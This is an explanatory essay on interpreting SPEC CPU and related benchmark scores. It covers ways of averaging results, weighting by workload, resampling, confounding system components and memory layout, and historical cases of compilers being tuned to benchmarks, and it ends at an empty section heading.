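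SPEC advises benchmarking one's own application "if you can". This mainly requires skilled labour to prepare the program, create a realistic load and check the results. A buyer who wants hardware makers to run the test on unreleased machines must also make it portable. The American laboratories that Richards and colleagues describe keep their lists of benchmarks short enough for makers to analyse within weeks, and try not to require round-the-clock support from the programs' developers. Meta has kept a small team working on DCPerf for several years.

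Whether the labour is worth it depends mostly on the size of the purchase. In the example of the 1,000 old servers, suppose a test of the application would have shown that a rival model at the same price runs it 1.4 times as fast. The company would then need 714 servers instead of 769. At $10,000 each, the test would save $550,000, which would easily pay for a few months of an engineer's time. A company replacing ten servers would need eight of either model, so the test would save nothing.

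A company can take a suite's published ratios for the programs that most resemble its own software and weight each by how much of the company's work it represents. This costs less than testing the application itself and may be more accurate than the suite's overall score. But Meta got its 28% error even after narrowing SPEC CPU to the programs it thought most relevant.

The company could instead choose the weights that best reproduce its application's speed on machines it already owns. This is risky with few machines. With 14 programs and four machines, many sets of weights may match the application's speed on all four exactly but predict different speeds on a fifth. It is safer to set the weights using some of the machines and record a forecast for the rest before running the application on them. DCPerf's users can run a similar check after adjusting its settings, such as the sizes of cached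 objects, which Su and colleagues took from Meta's traffic.

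## Combining results into one score

Few readers of SPEC results choose their own weights, because SPEC already publishes a single number for each suite. The tester runs the suite three times, and SPEC's software takes each program's median ratio. Alternatively, the tester runs it twice and the software takes the slower result. The software then multiplies the n ratios together and takes the nth root, which gives their geometric mean. If R₁ is the reference machine's time on the first program and X₁ is machine X's time, and so on for the others, then

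score of X = (R₁/X₁ × R₂/X₂ × … × Rₙ/Xₙ)^(1/n)

For CPU 2026, SPEC chose a Lenovo server with an Arm processor from 2019 as the reference machine. The choice has no effect on how two other machines compare, because dividing one score by the other cancels every R:

score of X / score of Y = (Y₁/X₁ × Y₂/X₂ × … × Yₙ/Xₙ)^(1/n)

A slower reference machine would raise both scores by the same factor.

### Two machines and two programs

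Suppose a suite contains only two programs, A and B. Machine X has a ratio of 2.0 on A and 1.0 on B, so its score is √2.0, or 1.41. Machine Y has ratios of 1.2 and 1.5, so its score is √1.8, or 1.34. X leads by 5%.

Now take users whose work would occupy the reference machine for 100 hours, divided between the two programs in different ways.

| Hours in A | Hours in B | Total on X | Total on Y | Faster machine |
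|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 80 | X, by 33% |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 75 | Neither |
| 20 | 80 | 90 | 70 | Y, by 29% |

The published lead of 5% is correct only for someone who spends about 56 of the 100 hours in A. Nobody at SPEC chose that mix, and it would differ for another pair of machines. Users therefore can't rely on an unweighted mean to predict the difference they would see on their own work.

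It also weights the programs implicitly, because the more programs of one kind the suite contains, the more that kind of work counts. If the committee added a third program that behaved just like B, X's score would fall to 1.26 and Y's would rise to 1.39, putting Y ahead by 11%.

Six of the ten programs in SPEC's first suite were floating-point programs in Fortran, and Dixit writes in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* that this bias significantly influenced the combined score, SPECmark89. When SPEC replaced the suite in 1992, its members voted not to combine integer and floating-point results again, even though SPECmark89 was popular.

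In *Hierarchical Means*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues combined 13 Java programs from three existing suites and ran them on a dual-processor Xeon machine and a Pentium 4 machine. The Xeon was 8% faster by the geometric mean. But five of the 13 were small numerical programs from the SciMark2 suite. These five behaved much alike, and the Pentium 4 beat the Xeon on three of them. Counting the five as one program would raise the Xeon's lead to 15%.

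Yoo and colleagues propose to correct for such repetition by clustering the programs, taking the geometric mean within each cluster, and then taking the geometric mean of those means. They consider this more objective than asking a committee to assign weights, but their results make that doubtful, because the Xeon's lead ranged from nothing to 30% depending on how many clusters they used and what they measured to form them. With the number of clusters they recommend, the lead was about 20% if they clustered by behaviour on the Xeon and 2% to 4% if they clustered by behaviour on the Pentium 4.

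A suite can have good reason to include similar programs. As Yoo and colleagues acknowledge, if users mostly run programs that strain memory, a fair sample of their work will contain many of them, and merging them would make the suite less representative.

### The dispute over means

Computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about how to average benchmark results. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) objected to the arithmetic mean of normalised results (results divided by those of a reference machine) because the choice of reference can change which machine looks faster. In the two-program example, with Y as the reference, X's ratios are 1.67 and 0.67. Their arithmetic mean is 1.17, so X looks 17% faster. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 0.6 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.05, so Y looks 5% faster. The geometric mean puts X 5% ahead in both cases, and Fleming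 and Wallace recommended it for normalised results.

That makes the geometric mean consistent, but it can still be a poor guide to how long the work will take. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, called it "consistently wrong". He took the time needed for a specified amount of computation as the ultimate measure of performance, so he held that any summary should follow total time. In his example, three computers run two programs of 100 million floating-point operations each. The table gives the means in millions of operations per second.

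| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total, seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean of speeds | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of speeds | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of speeds | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the slowest computer first. The geometric mean rates computers 1 and 2 as equal, though one takes nine times as long as the other. Only the harmonic mean, the number of programs divided by the sum of 1/speed, matches the ranking by total time, because it amounts to dividing total operations by total time.

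Smith also used one of Fleming and Wallace's own examples to argue against the geometric mean. With each program's running time weighted by its importance, one of three processors was the slowest, at 38 units of time against 28 and 32, yet it was the fastest by the weighted geometric mean. The disagreement was narrower than this suggests, because Fleming and Wallace had used the example themselves to show that averaging raw times is sound. For normalised results, Smith proposed adding up the times first and then dividing by the reference machine's total.

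The geometric mean can reflect a different mix of work when two computers are compared, but no mix of programs 1 and 2 reproduces the scores of all three computers. Computers 1 and 2 have equal geometric means, and they tie at 1,100 seconds if a user runs program 1 a hundred times for every run of program 2. With that mix, computer 3 needs 2,020 seconds, even though it has the best geometric mean. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, also warns that geometric means do not predict execution time.

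Smith's argument is decisive for anyone who knows their workload, but weaker for a published suite, whose total time also reflects its designers' arbitrary choices. On one 2019 system, SPEC's integer speed programs took between 5 and 13 minutes each. Adding up the times would give the longest program more than twice the weight of the shortest, only because the committee gave it a longer input. According to Dixit, SPEC chose the geometric mean partly because it gives each program the same weight and long-running programs do not unduly influence it.

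Mashey (2005), in *Summarizing performance is no mean feat*, reconciles the two sides by distinguishing a known workload from a sample of programs. The total time of a known workload can be found with algebra, and Smith's measures are right for it, whereas the average of a sample is a statistical estimate. Ratios between machines are suited to averaging as logarithms, because "twice as fast" and "half as fast" should be equally far from "equal". Converting that average back gives the geometric mean. Church and Alonso defend the geometric mean on similar grounds for general-purpose processors.

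Mashey assumes that the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution, which makes the geometric mean of the ratios also their median. A lead of 8% then means that a program picked at random from the population is as likely to gain more than 8% as less. This is useful to a designer who wants to help many unknown users, but it doesn't predict how long any one user's work will take.

Iqbal and John (2010), in *Confusion by All Means*, tested the assumption on published results for SPEC CPU2006. Of 2,125 integer results, only 19% to 33% fitted it, depending on the statistical test. The main cause of the poor fit was one program, libquantum, which compilers could spread across a machine's cores. The ten highest-scoring machines all had ratios above 600 on it. The geometric mean limits the influence of such an extreme result but does not remove it. If the other 11 programs had a geometric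 mean of 30, a ratio of 600 on libquantum would raise the score by 28%, to 38.5.

When Iqbal and John left libquantum out, more than 97% of the results passed two of the tests. This supports Mashey's model less than it seems to, because a test on 11 numbers detects only large departures from a bell curve. Iqbal and John are still right that SPEC should publish a measure of spread beside each score, such as the standard deviation divided by the mean, so that readers can see when one program accounts for much of the score.

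Madhav and colleagues rely on the larger 2026 suites to reduce the effect of any one program on the score. Doubling a machine's speed on one of 14 programs raises its score by 5%, compared with 7% in a suite of ten. The increase doesn't depend on how often the machine's owner runs that program.

### Repeating the runs and changing the programs

Running a suite again shows how much the times vary from run to run, but not how different the score would have been if the committee had chosen other programs. The uncertainty from the choice of programs can be far larger.

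Resampling gives a rough estimate of how much the scores would vary with a different choice of programs. An analyst draws one program's results at random, puts them back, and repeats this until there are as many draws as programs. The analyst then calculates the scores from the results drawn, and repeats the whole process many times. With only two programs, A and B, there are four equally likely outcomes (AA, AB, BA and BB).

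| Programs drawn | Score of X | Score of Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2.00 | 1.20 | X, by 67% |
| A, B | 1.41 | 1.34 | X, by 5% |
| B, A | 1.41 | 1.34 | X, by 5% |
| B, B | 1.00 | 1.50 | Y, by 50% |

X wins three times out of four, but its margins vary so much that the original 5% would mean very little even if running times were perfectly repeatable.

The 13 Java programs are a more realistic example. If random variation put each average running time off by about 1%, the errors would partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.4% in the Xeon's overall lead of 8%. Resampling the programs gives a much wider range. The middle 95% of draws run from a 14% lead for the Pentium 4 to a 33% lead for the Xeon, and the Pentium 4 comes out ahead in about 22% of all draws. Yoo and colleagues ran every program ten times on each machine, which makes the times more reliable but doesn't narrow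 that range.

Resampling assumes that the programs were chosen independently and at random from the target, but the five from SciMark2 came as a group. The range is therefore better read as a sign of how fragile the ranking is than as a true margin of error. It also doesn't account for kinds of program that the suite lacks.

SPEC CPU 2026 adds statistics such as quartiles and standard deviations to the raw output of its rate runs. These describe how much the times of a program's simultaneous copies vary, not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of programs. In a 1996 newsgroup post, Mashey called it "pretty silly" to argue over SPEC scores to three significant digits. He thought people should treat the scores as ranges because there are few programs and results differ so much between them.

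### MLPerf's separate results

MLPerf publishes a result for each test and no overall score, whereas BigBench's BBQpm combines loading time and query time in one formula. Separate results avoid hidden weights, so a company that recommends products to shoppers can look up the recommendation test without a text-to-video model affecting the answer. They also let a chipmaker enter only the tests that suit its product. An overall score would need either a rule for filling the gaps or results from every entrant on every test, and small companies might not have the engineers to tune a dozen models.

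But buyers still want a summary. Church and Alonso write that even the two numbers SPEC originally proposed were too complicated for the market. When a benchmark's organisers don't supply a summary, vendors produce their own, such as NVIDIA's total of 291 MLPerf wins. Counting wins is a crude way to combine results, because a lead of 1% counts as much as a lead of 100%. A geometric mean over a fixed set of tests would at least treat every vendor alike.

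For MLPerf, separate results are probably still better than one combined score. Its tests cover such different models that few buyers need all of them, and many know which kind of model they will run. Buyers of general-purpose processors know less about their future programs, so an average is more useful to them. SPEC also publishes every program's ratio beside the score, so readers can ignore the average.

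### How to read a published score

The individual ratios are the place to start. Mashey explained in the same series of posts that SPEC insisted on publishing all of them because only the reader can judge how much of their own work each program represents. He advised measuring one's own code on several machines, finding the programs in the suite whose ratios rise and fall with its speed, and concentrating on those.

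A reader who knows roughly how their computing time divides between kinds of program can then apply their own weights. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of time on the current machine, adding up to 1, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the new machine's ratios divided by the current machine's. Then

time on the new machine / time on the current machine = w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ

Suppose a company uses machine Y, spends half its time in program A and half in B, and is considering X. X is 1.67 times as fast as Y on A and 0.67 times as fast on B, so the same work would take 0.5/1.67 + 0.5/0.67, or 1.05 times as long. X would be slightly slower for this company, despite its higher score. An easy mistake is to weight the published ratios by the company's shares, which would make X and Y look equal. That calculation assumes the company's time would also divide evenly on SPEC's reference machine.

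A reader who doesn't know the weights can at least remove one program at a time and recalculate both scores. The Xeon stays ahead whichever of the 13 Java programs is removed, with a lead of 4% to 16%. But removing the two programs that favour it most, a chart-drawing program and a 3D renderer, puts the Pentium 4 ahead by 2%. A lead that depends on two programs out of 13 is a poor reason to pay much more for a machine, unless the buyer runs programs like those two. Similar programs should be removed together, because if two near-copies favour the same machine, removing only one leaves the other still raising that machine's score.

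## Separating the component from the system that runs it

Removing programs from a comparison shows how much a lead depends on the choice of workloads, but not how much of it comes from the processor. The rest of the system also affects running time. SPEC says in its documentation that the suites intentionally depend on more than the processor, and describes results in its run rules as "for systems, not just for chips". Yet Madhav and colleagues introduce SPEC CPU 2026 as a suite for measuring processor performance, and people often quote its scores as if they measured the chip alone.

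Suppose a reviewer tests processor X in a machine with slow memory and processor Y in a machine with fast memory. The table shows what each processor would score with each kind of memory.

| | Slow memory | Fast memory |
|---|---|---|
| Processor X | 100 | 110 |
| Processor Y | 95 | 125 |

The reviewer publishes 100 for X, tested with slow memory, and 125 for Y, tested with fast memory, so Y looks 25% faster. With fast memory in both machines, Y would lead by 14%, and with slow memory in both, it would trail by 5%. Part of the published lead therefore comes from the memory. No single figure describes the processor's share, because Y gains more from fast memory than X does.

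### One processor in 16 configurations

In *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the rest of a machine can affect a processor's benchmark results. The group includes Zhan and developed its method from his general theory of evaluation. They tested one x86 processor model in 16 configurations of a two-chip machine that can run 56 threads at once. By their account, they kept the SPEC CPU 2017 programs, the inputs, the optimisation level (-O3) and the number of copies or threads the same throughout. Results still varied by 4.01% to 231.27%, depending on the program. If these percentages compare the slowest run with the fastest, the most sensitive program took 3.3 times as long in one configuration as in another. The overall scores also varied widely.

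| SPEC CPU 2017 suite | Variation in the score |
|---|---|
| SPECrate Floating Point | 43% |
| SPECrate Integer | 58% |
| SPECspeed Floating Point | 72% |
| SPECspeed Integer | 142% |

The compiler, operating system, memory, disk and their settings could still vary. Wang and colleagues don't list the 16 configurations, so readers can't tell which of these caused the variation. The compiler is a plausible cause, since both speed suites varied more than the matching rate suites. SPEC lets compilers automatically spread a program over several cores in speed runs, but not in rate runs.

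The range is also a poor guide to what buyers will see in practice. Some of the 16 results came from the group's own tests and others from SPEC's website, where vendors publish scores for carefully tuned systems. Vendors also choose their own compiler settings, so the published results probably didn't all use plain -O3. The experiment is good evidence that a score quoted for "this processor" can be badly misleading, but not of how large the error usually is.

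### Sampling configurations and matching them

Wang and colleagues propose testing processors in many configurations instead of one. Their method has four steps.

1. Decide what to compare: the processor alone, or the processor together with, say, its compiler.
2. List every other component that affects the running time, and the settings each could have.
3. Draw configurations at random from that list and run both processors in each one.
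4. For each configuration, subtract one processor's time from the other's. Average the differences and calculate a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the test has found no clear difference.

They tried this on the x86 machine and a 64-core Arm machine with the same amounts of memory and disk space and the same GCC version. For each of the 43 programs, they drew 32 combinations of input size, optimisation level and number of copies or threads. On SPEC's GCC benchmark, the x86 machine was 24 seconds faster on average, but the 99% confidence interval ran from 18 seconds slower to 66 seconds faster. In what Wang and colleagues call SPEC's recommended configuration, the x86 machine was 194 seconds faster.

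That last comparison understates the Arm machine's performance, because the Arm machine ran 64 copies while the x86 machine ran 56. SPEC's rate score formula multiplies by the number of copies, but Wang and colleagues compared the raw times, which didn't account for the Arm machine doing 14% more work.

A more basic problem is that the trial doesn't address the variation Wang and colleagues started with. Their first experiment varied everything except the input, the optimisation level and the number of copies, whereas the trial varied those three settings and fixed the compiler, operating system, memory and disk. They limited the trial this way to keep the number of configurations manageable. The method could in principle cover the other components, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so without requiring too many configurations.

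Wang and colleagues also say that their configurations reflect real-world use, but give no data about use. The number of copies or threads could take 131 values, from 1 to 300, and 75 of these exceed the 56 threads that the x86 machine can run at once. If each value was equally likely, more than half the tests overloaded that machine. Run times for the GCC benchmark ranged from 1.1 to 1,197 seconds. They warn that people might attribute such differences to the processor, but much of that range presumably comes from larger inputs and more copies.

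Some of the findings support testing more than one configuration. On the x86 machine, the weather program wrf ran fastest with 35 threads on one input and with 53 to 56 on the others. Another program, exchange2, ran faster at the lowest optimisation level than at the highest.

Their reason for subtracting times is less convincing. When they averaged ratios for the floating-point rate programs, the Arm and x86 machines each looked slower when the other was the baseline. Fleming and Wallace described this flaw of the arithmetic mean, and a geometric mean would remove it. Averaging differences in seconds also removes it, but gives the longest runs the most influence.

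### The test against factorial designs and randomised trials

Wang and colleagues compared their method with others using only exchange2. They combined ten inputs, three optimisation levels and 24 thread counts into 720 configurations and ran them all on both machines. The Arm machine was 119 seconds faster on average. They repeated most of the methods 10,000 times to see how often each one's 99% confidence interval contained this true difference.

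| Method | Configurations per processor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC's configuration, as they define it | 1 | 0% |
| Two-level factorial design | 8 | 25.1% |
| Matched random sample (their method) | 32 | 97.3% |
| Randomised trial | 150 | 90.0% |
| Randomised trial | 350 | 99.1% |
| Full factorial design | 720 | 100% |

A two-level factorial design picks one low and one high value for each of the three settings and tests all eight combinations. A full factorial design tests every possible combination. In the randomised trial, each processor gets a different random set of configurations.

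Matching works better than a randomised trial. Suppose processor X needs 100 seconds in an easy configuration and 1,000 in a hard one, while Y needs 90 and 900. In matched tests, Y is faster in both configurations. If random assignment gives X the easy configuration and Y the hard one, X appears to be 800 seconds faster. Doctors often have to randomise because they can't give the same patient two treatments under identical conditions. A benchmark tester can run both processors in the same configuration, and so has little reason to randomise.

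The other low scores are weaker evidence about the methods. Factorial designs are mainly for finding out which settings matter, not for estimating an average over 720 configurations. Wang and colleagues also seem to have counted three repeats of each of the eight combinations as 24 separate results, which would make the confidence interval at least 1.7 times too narrow. SPEC scored 0% because one configuration did not match the average, which SPEC never claimed to estimate.

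### SPEC's reply

Madhav and colleagues cite the BenchCouncil paper and reject its criticism. They say such critics wrongly assume that SPEC prescribes compiler settings, thread counts or operating systems, and so confuse the rules for published results with the wider purpose of the suites. They use a tape measure as an analogy to argue that users may explore any configuration, as long as they document it.

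Wang and colleagues treat -O3 and one copy per hardware thread as SPEC's recommendation, but SPEC lets testers choose the optimization level and the number of copies. The suite also does not prevent anyone from studying many configurations, since Wang and colleagues ran its programs in 1,376 of them.

SPEC also requires testers who publish results to name the processor and give its clock speeds, the number of chips, cores and threads in use, the cache sizes, the amount of memory and any choice about its arrangement that affects speed. They must also describe the storage, operating system, compilers, firmware settings and any relevant background services they shut down. In one of SPEC's examples, a company's standard installation script makes 278 undocumented changes, including 34 that "no one remembers", and the tester must still find and report every change that affects the score. SPEC CPU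 has no independent auditors, so it relies on the tester's honesty, peer review and other people's ability to reproduce the result.

None of this shows how much each component contributed to a score. In the example of processors X and Y, readers would learn from full documentation that one machine had slow memory and the other fast, but they would still need the two missing scores to work out how much the memory contributed. They can look for published results from pairs of systems that differ in only one component, but SPEC doesn't require vendors to publish such pairs.

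### Base, peak and the choice of compiler

SPEC supplies source code, so testers must choose how to compile it. For a base score, they must use the same compilers and optimisation settings for all the programs in a suite that share a language, except for approved changes that a program needs to work. For a peak score, they may tune each program separately, run a different number of copies of each, and have the compiler optimise using data from a trial run on the training input. SPEC intends base to reflect the performance available to users who care about speed but don't want to tune individual programs. Peak is optional, and vendors can't publish it on SPEC's website without base.

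The gap between peak and base scores shows how much individual tuning added on one machine. A small gap is hard to interpret, though, because the rules allow testers to report a base result as peak, so equal scores may only mean that nobody tuned the benchmarks individually.

SPEC CPU's base score doesn't isolate the processor, because its rules require consistent compilation across the programs on one machine but not across machines. One chipmaker can use its own highly tuned compiler while another uses GCC, and both will have valid base scores.

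The 2026 edition partly addresses this by labelling each result as using vendor-supported or community-supported compilers. Community-supported compilers must be open source, with many contributors and public bug tracking. Madhav and colleagues explain that GCC and LLVM are widely used and perform differently from vendors' compilers. A company that compiles its software with GCC can therefore ignore scores obtained with compilers it won't use.

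But even two versions of the same community compiler can give different results. In jia.je's *SPEC INT 2026 Intel i9 12900KS O3 GCC 15* and *SPEC INT 2026 Intel i9 12900KS O3 GCC 16*, GCC 16 cut the time for zstd from 146 seconds to 137 but made cppcheck 3% slower, and the overall score rose by less than 1%. A new version can make a much larger difference, as it did for Stockfish in tests by Lin and colleagues.

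### Settings that look harmless

Two tests with the same hardware, compiler and optimisation settings can still differ in ways that few testers would think to record. Before a program can run, a linker joins its separately compiled files. The order in which it receives them changes where the code sits in memory, but not what the program does. Unix-like systems also load a user's environment variables, such as the user name, into memory ahead of the stack, where the program keeps temporary data, so a longer user name can shift that data.

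In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether link order and environment size affect the speed-up from GCC's -O3 setting over -O2 on 12 C programs from SPEC CPU2006. Across 33 link orders of the Perl interpreter, the speed-up ranged from 0.92, a slowdown, to 1.10. For lbm, changing only the size of the environment moved it from 0.88 to 1.09.

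These are extreme cases. For a typical program, link order changed the speed-up by 2 percentage points on a Core 2 processor and 8 on a Pentium 4. On a simulated processor, Mytkowicz and colleagues traced the effect in the compression program bzip2 to a single heavily used loop, which ran faster if it fitted in one cache line.

Repeating a test doesn't expose this kind of bias, because each layout gives almost the same time on every run. Averaging over a suite doesn't remove it, since the average speed-up for all 12 programs still varied by 7% across 66 layouts. Giving every tester the same link order isn't enough either, because the best order for the Perl interpreter on one processor was not the best on the other.

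Mytkowicz and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to vary the layout deliberately. They combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes and found that -O3 sped up the Perl interpreter by 0.7 ± 0.3%. The second is to test the suspected cause directly. When they forced the stack to start at the same address, environment size no longer affected the speed-up for any program except the Perl interpreter, which also copies the environment into another part of memory.

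Mytkowicz et al. looked at 88 experimental papers and found none that dealt adequately with measurement bias, though the median speed-up those papers reported was only 10%. Their own measurements of the bias come from processors that are now very old, and they compared compiler settings, not processors. But every processor is sensitive to memory layout to some degree, so a 2% lead measured with one layout is weak evidence that one processor is better. SPEC's disclosure rules do little to solve this, because testers who don't know that the length of a user name can affect the result won't report it.

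### Identical copies and mixed loads

Other programs running at the same time also affect a processor's speed. The table shows the order in which three cores would run three programs in an ordinary SPECrate run and in Rolling Round-Robin Rate, the exhibition mode in the 2026 edition.

| Core | SPECrate | Rolling Round-Robin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | zstd, SQLite, GCC | zstd, SQLite, GCC |
| 2 | zstd, SQLite, GCC | SQLite, GCC, zstd |
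| 3 | zstd, SQLite, GCC | GCC, zstd, SQLite |

Every core does the same work in both modes, but zstd competes with two other copies of itself in the first and with SQLite and GCC in the second. In the rolling mode, each core starts its next program without waiting for the others, so the mix of programs changes as the shorter ones finish.

In *Rolling Round-Robin Rate* (2026), Madhav, Müllner and colleagues ran 48 copies of the integer suite in both modes on an AmpereOne machine. The table gives the overall score and the results for some of the 14 programs.

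| Program | Identical copies | Mixed load | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| vpr (circuit layout) | 88.8 | 96.0 | +8.1% |
| GCC | 80.4 | 84.3 | +4.9% |
| omnetpp (network simulation) | 96.8 | 101.0 | +4.3% |
| Stockfish | 154.0 | 158.7 | +3.1% |
| SQLite | 82.7 | 82.2 | −0.6% |
| ntest | 116.6 | 113.4 | −2.7% |
| LLVM | 103.5 | 98.1 | −5.2% |
| All 14 programs | 106.6 | 108.2 | +1.5% |

A second schedule, in which each core moved five places down the list at a time, gave an overall score of 108.1, so the order of rotation hardly mattered.

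The paper suggests that the change in a program's score could indicate how much it depends on memory. Programs that need a lot of memory bandwidth should gain when the programs running alongside them need less, while programs that mostly calculate should be almost unaffected. The results fit this only loosely, because LLVM lost 5.2% when the prediction was either a gain or almost no change. This is possibly because identical copies share the same program code and often the same input files, so a shared cache may serve them better than it serves a mixture, although GCC is also a very large program and it gained.

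To score the rolling mode, the paper proposes taking the geometric mean of the program ratios on each core and then averaging these means across the cores:

score = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_M) / M

Here M is the number of copies and G₁ is the geometric mean for the first copy. The proposal also reports the standard deviation of these means as a percentage of the score. If three cores have means of 10, 10 and 7, the score is 9 and the standard deviation is 16% of it, from which a buyer would see that one core is much slower. In the test with 48 copies, the standard deviation was only 0.3% of the score.

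With 48 copies and 14 programs, the starting mixture can't be even: six programs start on four cores each and eight start on three. The last programs to finish also run on a machine that is no longer fully busy. The load may have been light in any case, since AmpereOne machines can have up to 192 cores. The paper tested only one machine, so its results can't show whether a mixed load would change which of two processors scores higher.

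### What a report must state

Anyone who wants to credit a gain to one component should report at least the following:

- **Everything that differed between the tests.** If the compiler changed as well as the processor, the gain belongs to the two together.
- **The full configuration of both machines**, in the detail that SPEC requires, including the number of cores, copies and threads in use.
- **Results with more than one setting of any other component that could change the answer.** For processors X and Y, this would mean testing both with slow and with fast memory.
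- **The kind of load**, since a program may run faster or slower beside different neighbours than beside copies of itself.
- **The variation across several memory layouts**, if the gain is only a few per cent.

Test conditions are hardest to match when processors have different instruction sets. *Inconsistent Measurement Context*, a guide to mistakes in evaluation, warns that the more two systems differ, the harder it is to test them under the same conditions. Even if a tester uses GCC on both an x86 and an Arm machine, GCC may produce better code for one than for the other. The tester can run the benchmark twice on each machine, once with the same community compiler and once with the best compiler available for that machine. If the same processor leads both times, the choice of compiler probably doesn't explain its lead.

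Processor designers need this kind of evidence, as do buyers who plan to put a chip into a machine of their own design. A buyer who will purchase the exact machine the vendor tested and compile software the same way doesn't need to know which component is responsible for its performance.

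## Detecting optimisation for the suite and deciding when to replace it

Even on the exact machine the vendor tested, a buyer's programs may run more slowly than the score suggests, because the vendor's compiler may speed up the benchmark and little else. Mashey (1995), in *gcc as benchmark?*, and later newsgroup posts, ranked the ways of raising a score from sensible to dishonest. At the sensible end, compiler writers use a benchmark to find weaknesses in the code their compiler produces, and fixing these helps every program they affect. Further along, they add an optimisation that fits a few lines of one benchmark and is of little use elsewhere. At the dishonest end, the compiler checks whether it is compiling the benchmark. One Fortran compiler searched its input for "DONGARRA", the surname of Linpack's author, and could produce perfect code for Linpack if it found the name.

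### Telling the gains apart

A tester can't tell from a higher score alone which method produced it. To find the cause, they can measure how much faster a program runs with the suspect compiler than with an older one, then change something and measure the speedup again.

| What the tester changes | Gain that helps the target too | Gain that helps only programs like the suite's | Compiler that recognises the benchmark |
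|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Remains | Remains | Disappears if the trick relies on the data |
| The names in the source, or the source itself | Remains | Remains | Disappears if the trick relies on the code |
| The program, replaced by held-out programs from the target | Appears there too | Mostly disappears | Disappears |

Held-out programs are ones that nobody used while developing the compiler.

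A compiler for Intel's i860 processor, which made Dhrystone results 30–40% higher than engineers expected, would have failed the first test. Dhrystone spends much of its time copying a 30-character string, and the compiler padded the string to 32 characters so that the processor could copy it in four instructions. This works only if the string is known at compile time, so reading it from a file would have removed the gain.

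A changed result doesn't prove cheating. According to jia.je, one compiler setting cut the chess program Stockfish's running time by 10% on one of its three inputs and by more than half on the other two. The inputs exercise different parts of the program, so the gains can differ this much without any cheating.

Rewriting the source can also wrongly suggest that a compiler was tuned to the benchmark. *Has Sun broken SPECfp2k?* (McCalpin, 2001) describes an example from swim, a weather program. When SPEC moved swim from CPU95 to CPU2000, it added one line to a loop that read its data in an inefficient order. Many compilers had been able to correct the order, but with the extra line they could no longer establish that this was safe. Most of the affected machines lost at least half their speed on the program.

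Renaming variables and files is a safer test, because no legitimate optimisation depends on names. Renaming can still shift code in memory and change the speed by a few per cent, so the tester should look for larger losses. Testing on held-out programs comes closest to answering the buyer's question, as long as the tester chooses them before seeing any results.

### matrix300: a real improvement that spoiled the score

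SPEC's first suite, released in 1989, included matrix300, which only multiplied matrices. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, reports that the benchmark spent 99% of its time in a single line of code.

The program calculates each number in the product by working along a row of one matrix and down a column of the other. If each number takes eight bytes, a 300 × 300 matrix takes 720,000 bytes. Mashey recalls that a cache of 128 kilobytes was "huge" at the time, so the cache had often discarded a number before the program needed it again. Compiler writers solved this with blocking, which reorders the loops so that the program works on small squares of each matrix. With squares of 50 × 50, the program can use each number 50 times before replacing it in the cache. It does the same arithmetic but accesses memory far less often.

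On IBM's Powerstation 550, a compiler with blocking made matrix300 more than nine times as fast. The program's ratio to the reference machine reached 729.8, while most of the others had ratios between about 30 and 140. Eight of the ten programs hardly changed, and the other one that gained, nasa7, also consisted of small numerical kernels. A ninefold gain on one program in ten raises the geometric mean by 25%, so matrix300 alone could have made the machine look that much faster.

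Mashey considers this legitimate progress. Blocking works on matrices of other sizes and in other programs, so users who mostly multiplied large matrices got a much faster machine. But the eight unchanged programs acted as a held-out test, and they showed that most users would gain nothing. SPEC had included matrix300 to exercise the memory system. After blocking, it barely did so, and SPEC left it out of the 1992 suite.

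In a more dubious case, compiler writers raised the 1992 suite's integer score by about 20% by speeding up a few lines of a program called eqntott. Another engineer, Cliff Click, replied to Mashey that the trick was a special case of a useful technique, processing several small numbers at once. Mashey did not object to the general technique, but everything he had seen suggested that compilers were matching eqntott's code very precisely. Click agreed that they generally applied the trick only to very close matches.

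Intel's version of the trick also contained an error. With SPEC's data, the faulty code left the loop early but still produced the right answer, so it passed SPEC's check. A different input might have exposed both the error and how narrow the optimisation was.

### libquantum: one program and many cores

SPEC's *462.libquantum* describes a program in the 2006 suite that simulates a quantum computer, including an algorithm for factoring numbers. Compilers could optimise its inner loop and divide the work among cores, while most other integer programs gained much less from extra cores.

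Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, studied SPEC integer results since 1995, including 9,285 speed results for the 2006 suite. They found that no other program had an influence on the score comparable to libquantum's, but that machines with high libquantum results did not necessarily rank near the top overall. Iqbal and John's ten highest-scoring machines, however, all had very high libquantum ratios. These findings would both make sense if most vendors used the same optimisation, because it would raise nearly all the scores without changing their order much. In that case, libquantum did less harm to comparisons between current machines than to forecasts of how much faster a new machine would run a buyer's own software.

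The study's estimate of the effect of automatic parallelisation is less reliable. In Wang and colleagues' model, turning it on adds 2.2 to the natural logarithm of the score, multiplying the score by nine. But the model includes only the number of cores and the compiler setting, not the year. Machines tested with automatic parallelisation are mostly newer, so the estimate also includes the effect of years of other hardware improvements.

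In the 1990s, SPEC allowed a compiler to parallelise a program if it could do so without changes to the source. Mashey objected that this makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose two machines each have two processors and score 20. In the first, each processor would score 11 alone, and the compiler divides the work between them almost perfectly. In the second, each processor would score 20 alone, and the compiler doesn't parallelise the program. Somebody who runs many independent jobs would get nearly twice as much work out of the second machine.

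SPEC dropped libquantum from the 2017 suite. Wang and colleagues think its outsized influence was the likely reason.

### xalancbmk: prior knowledge of the benchmark

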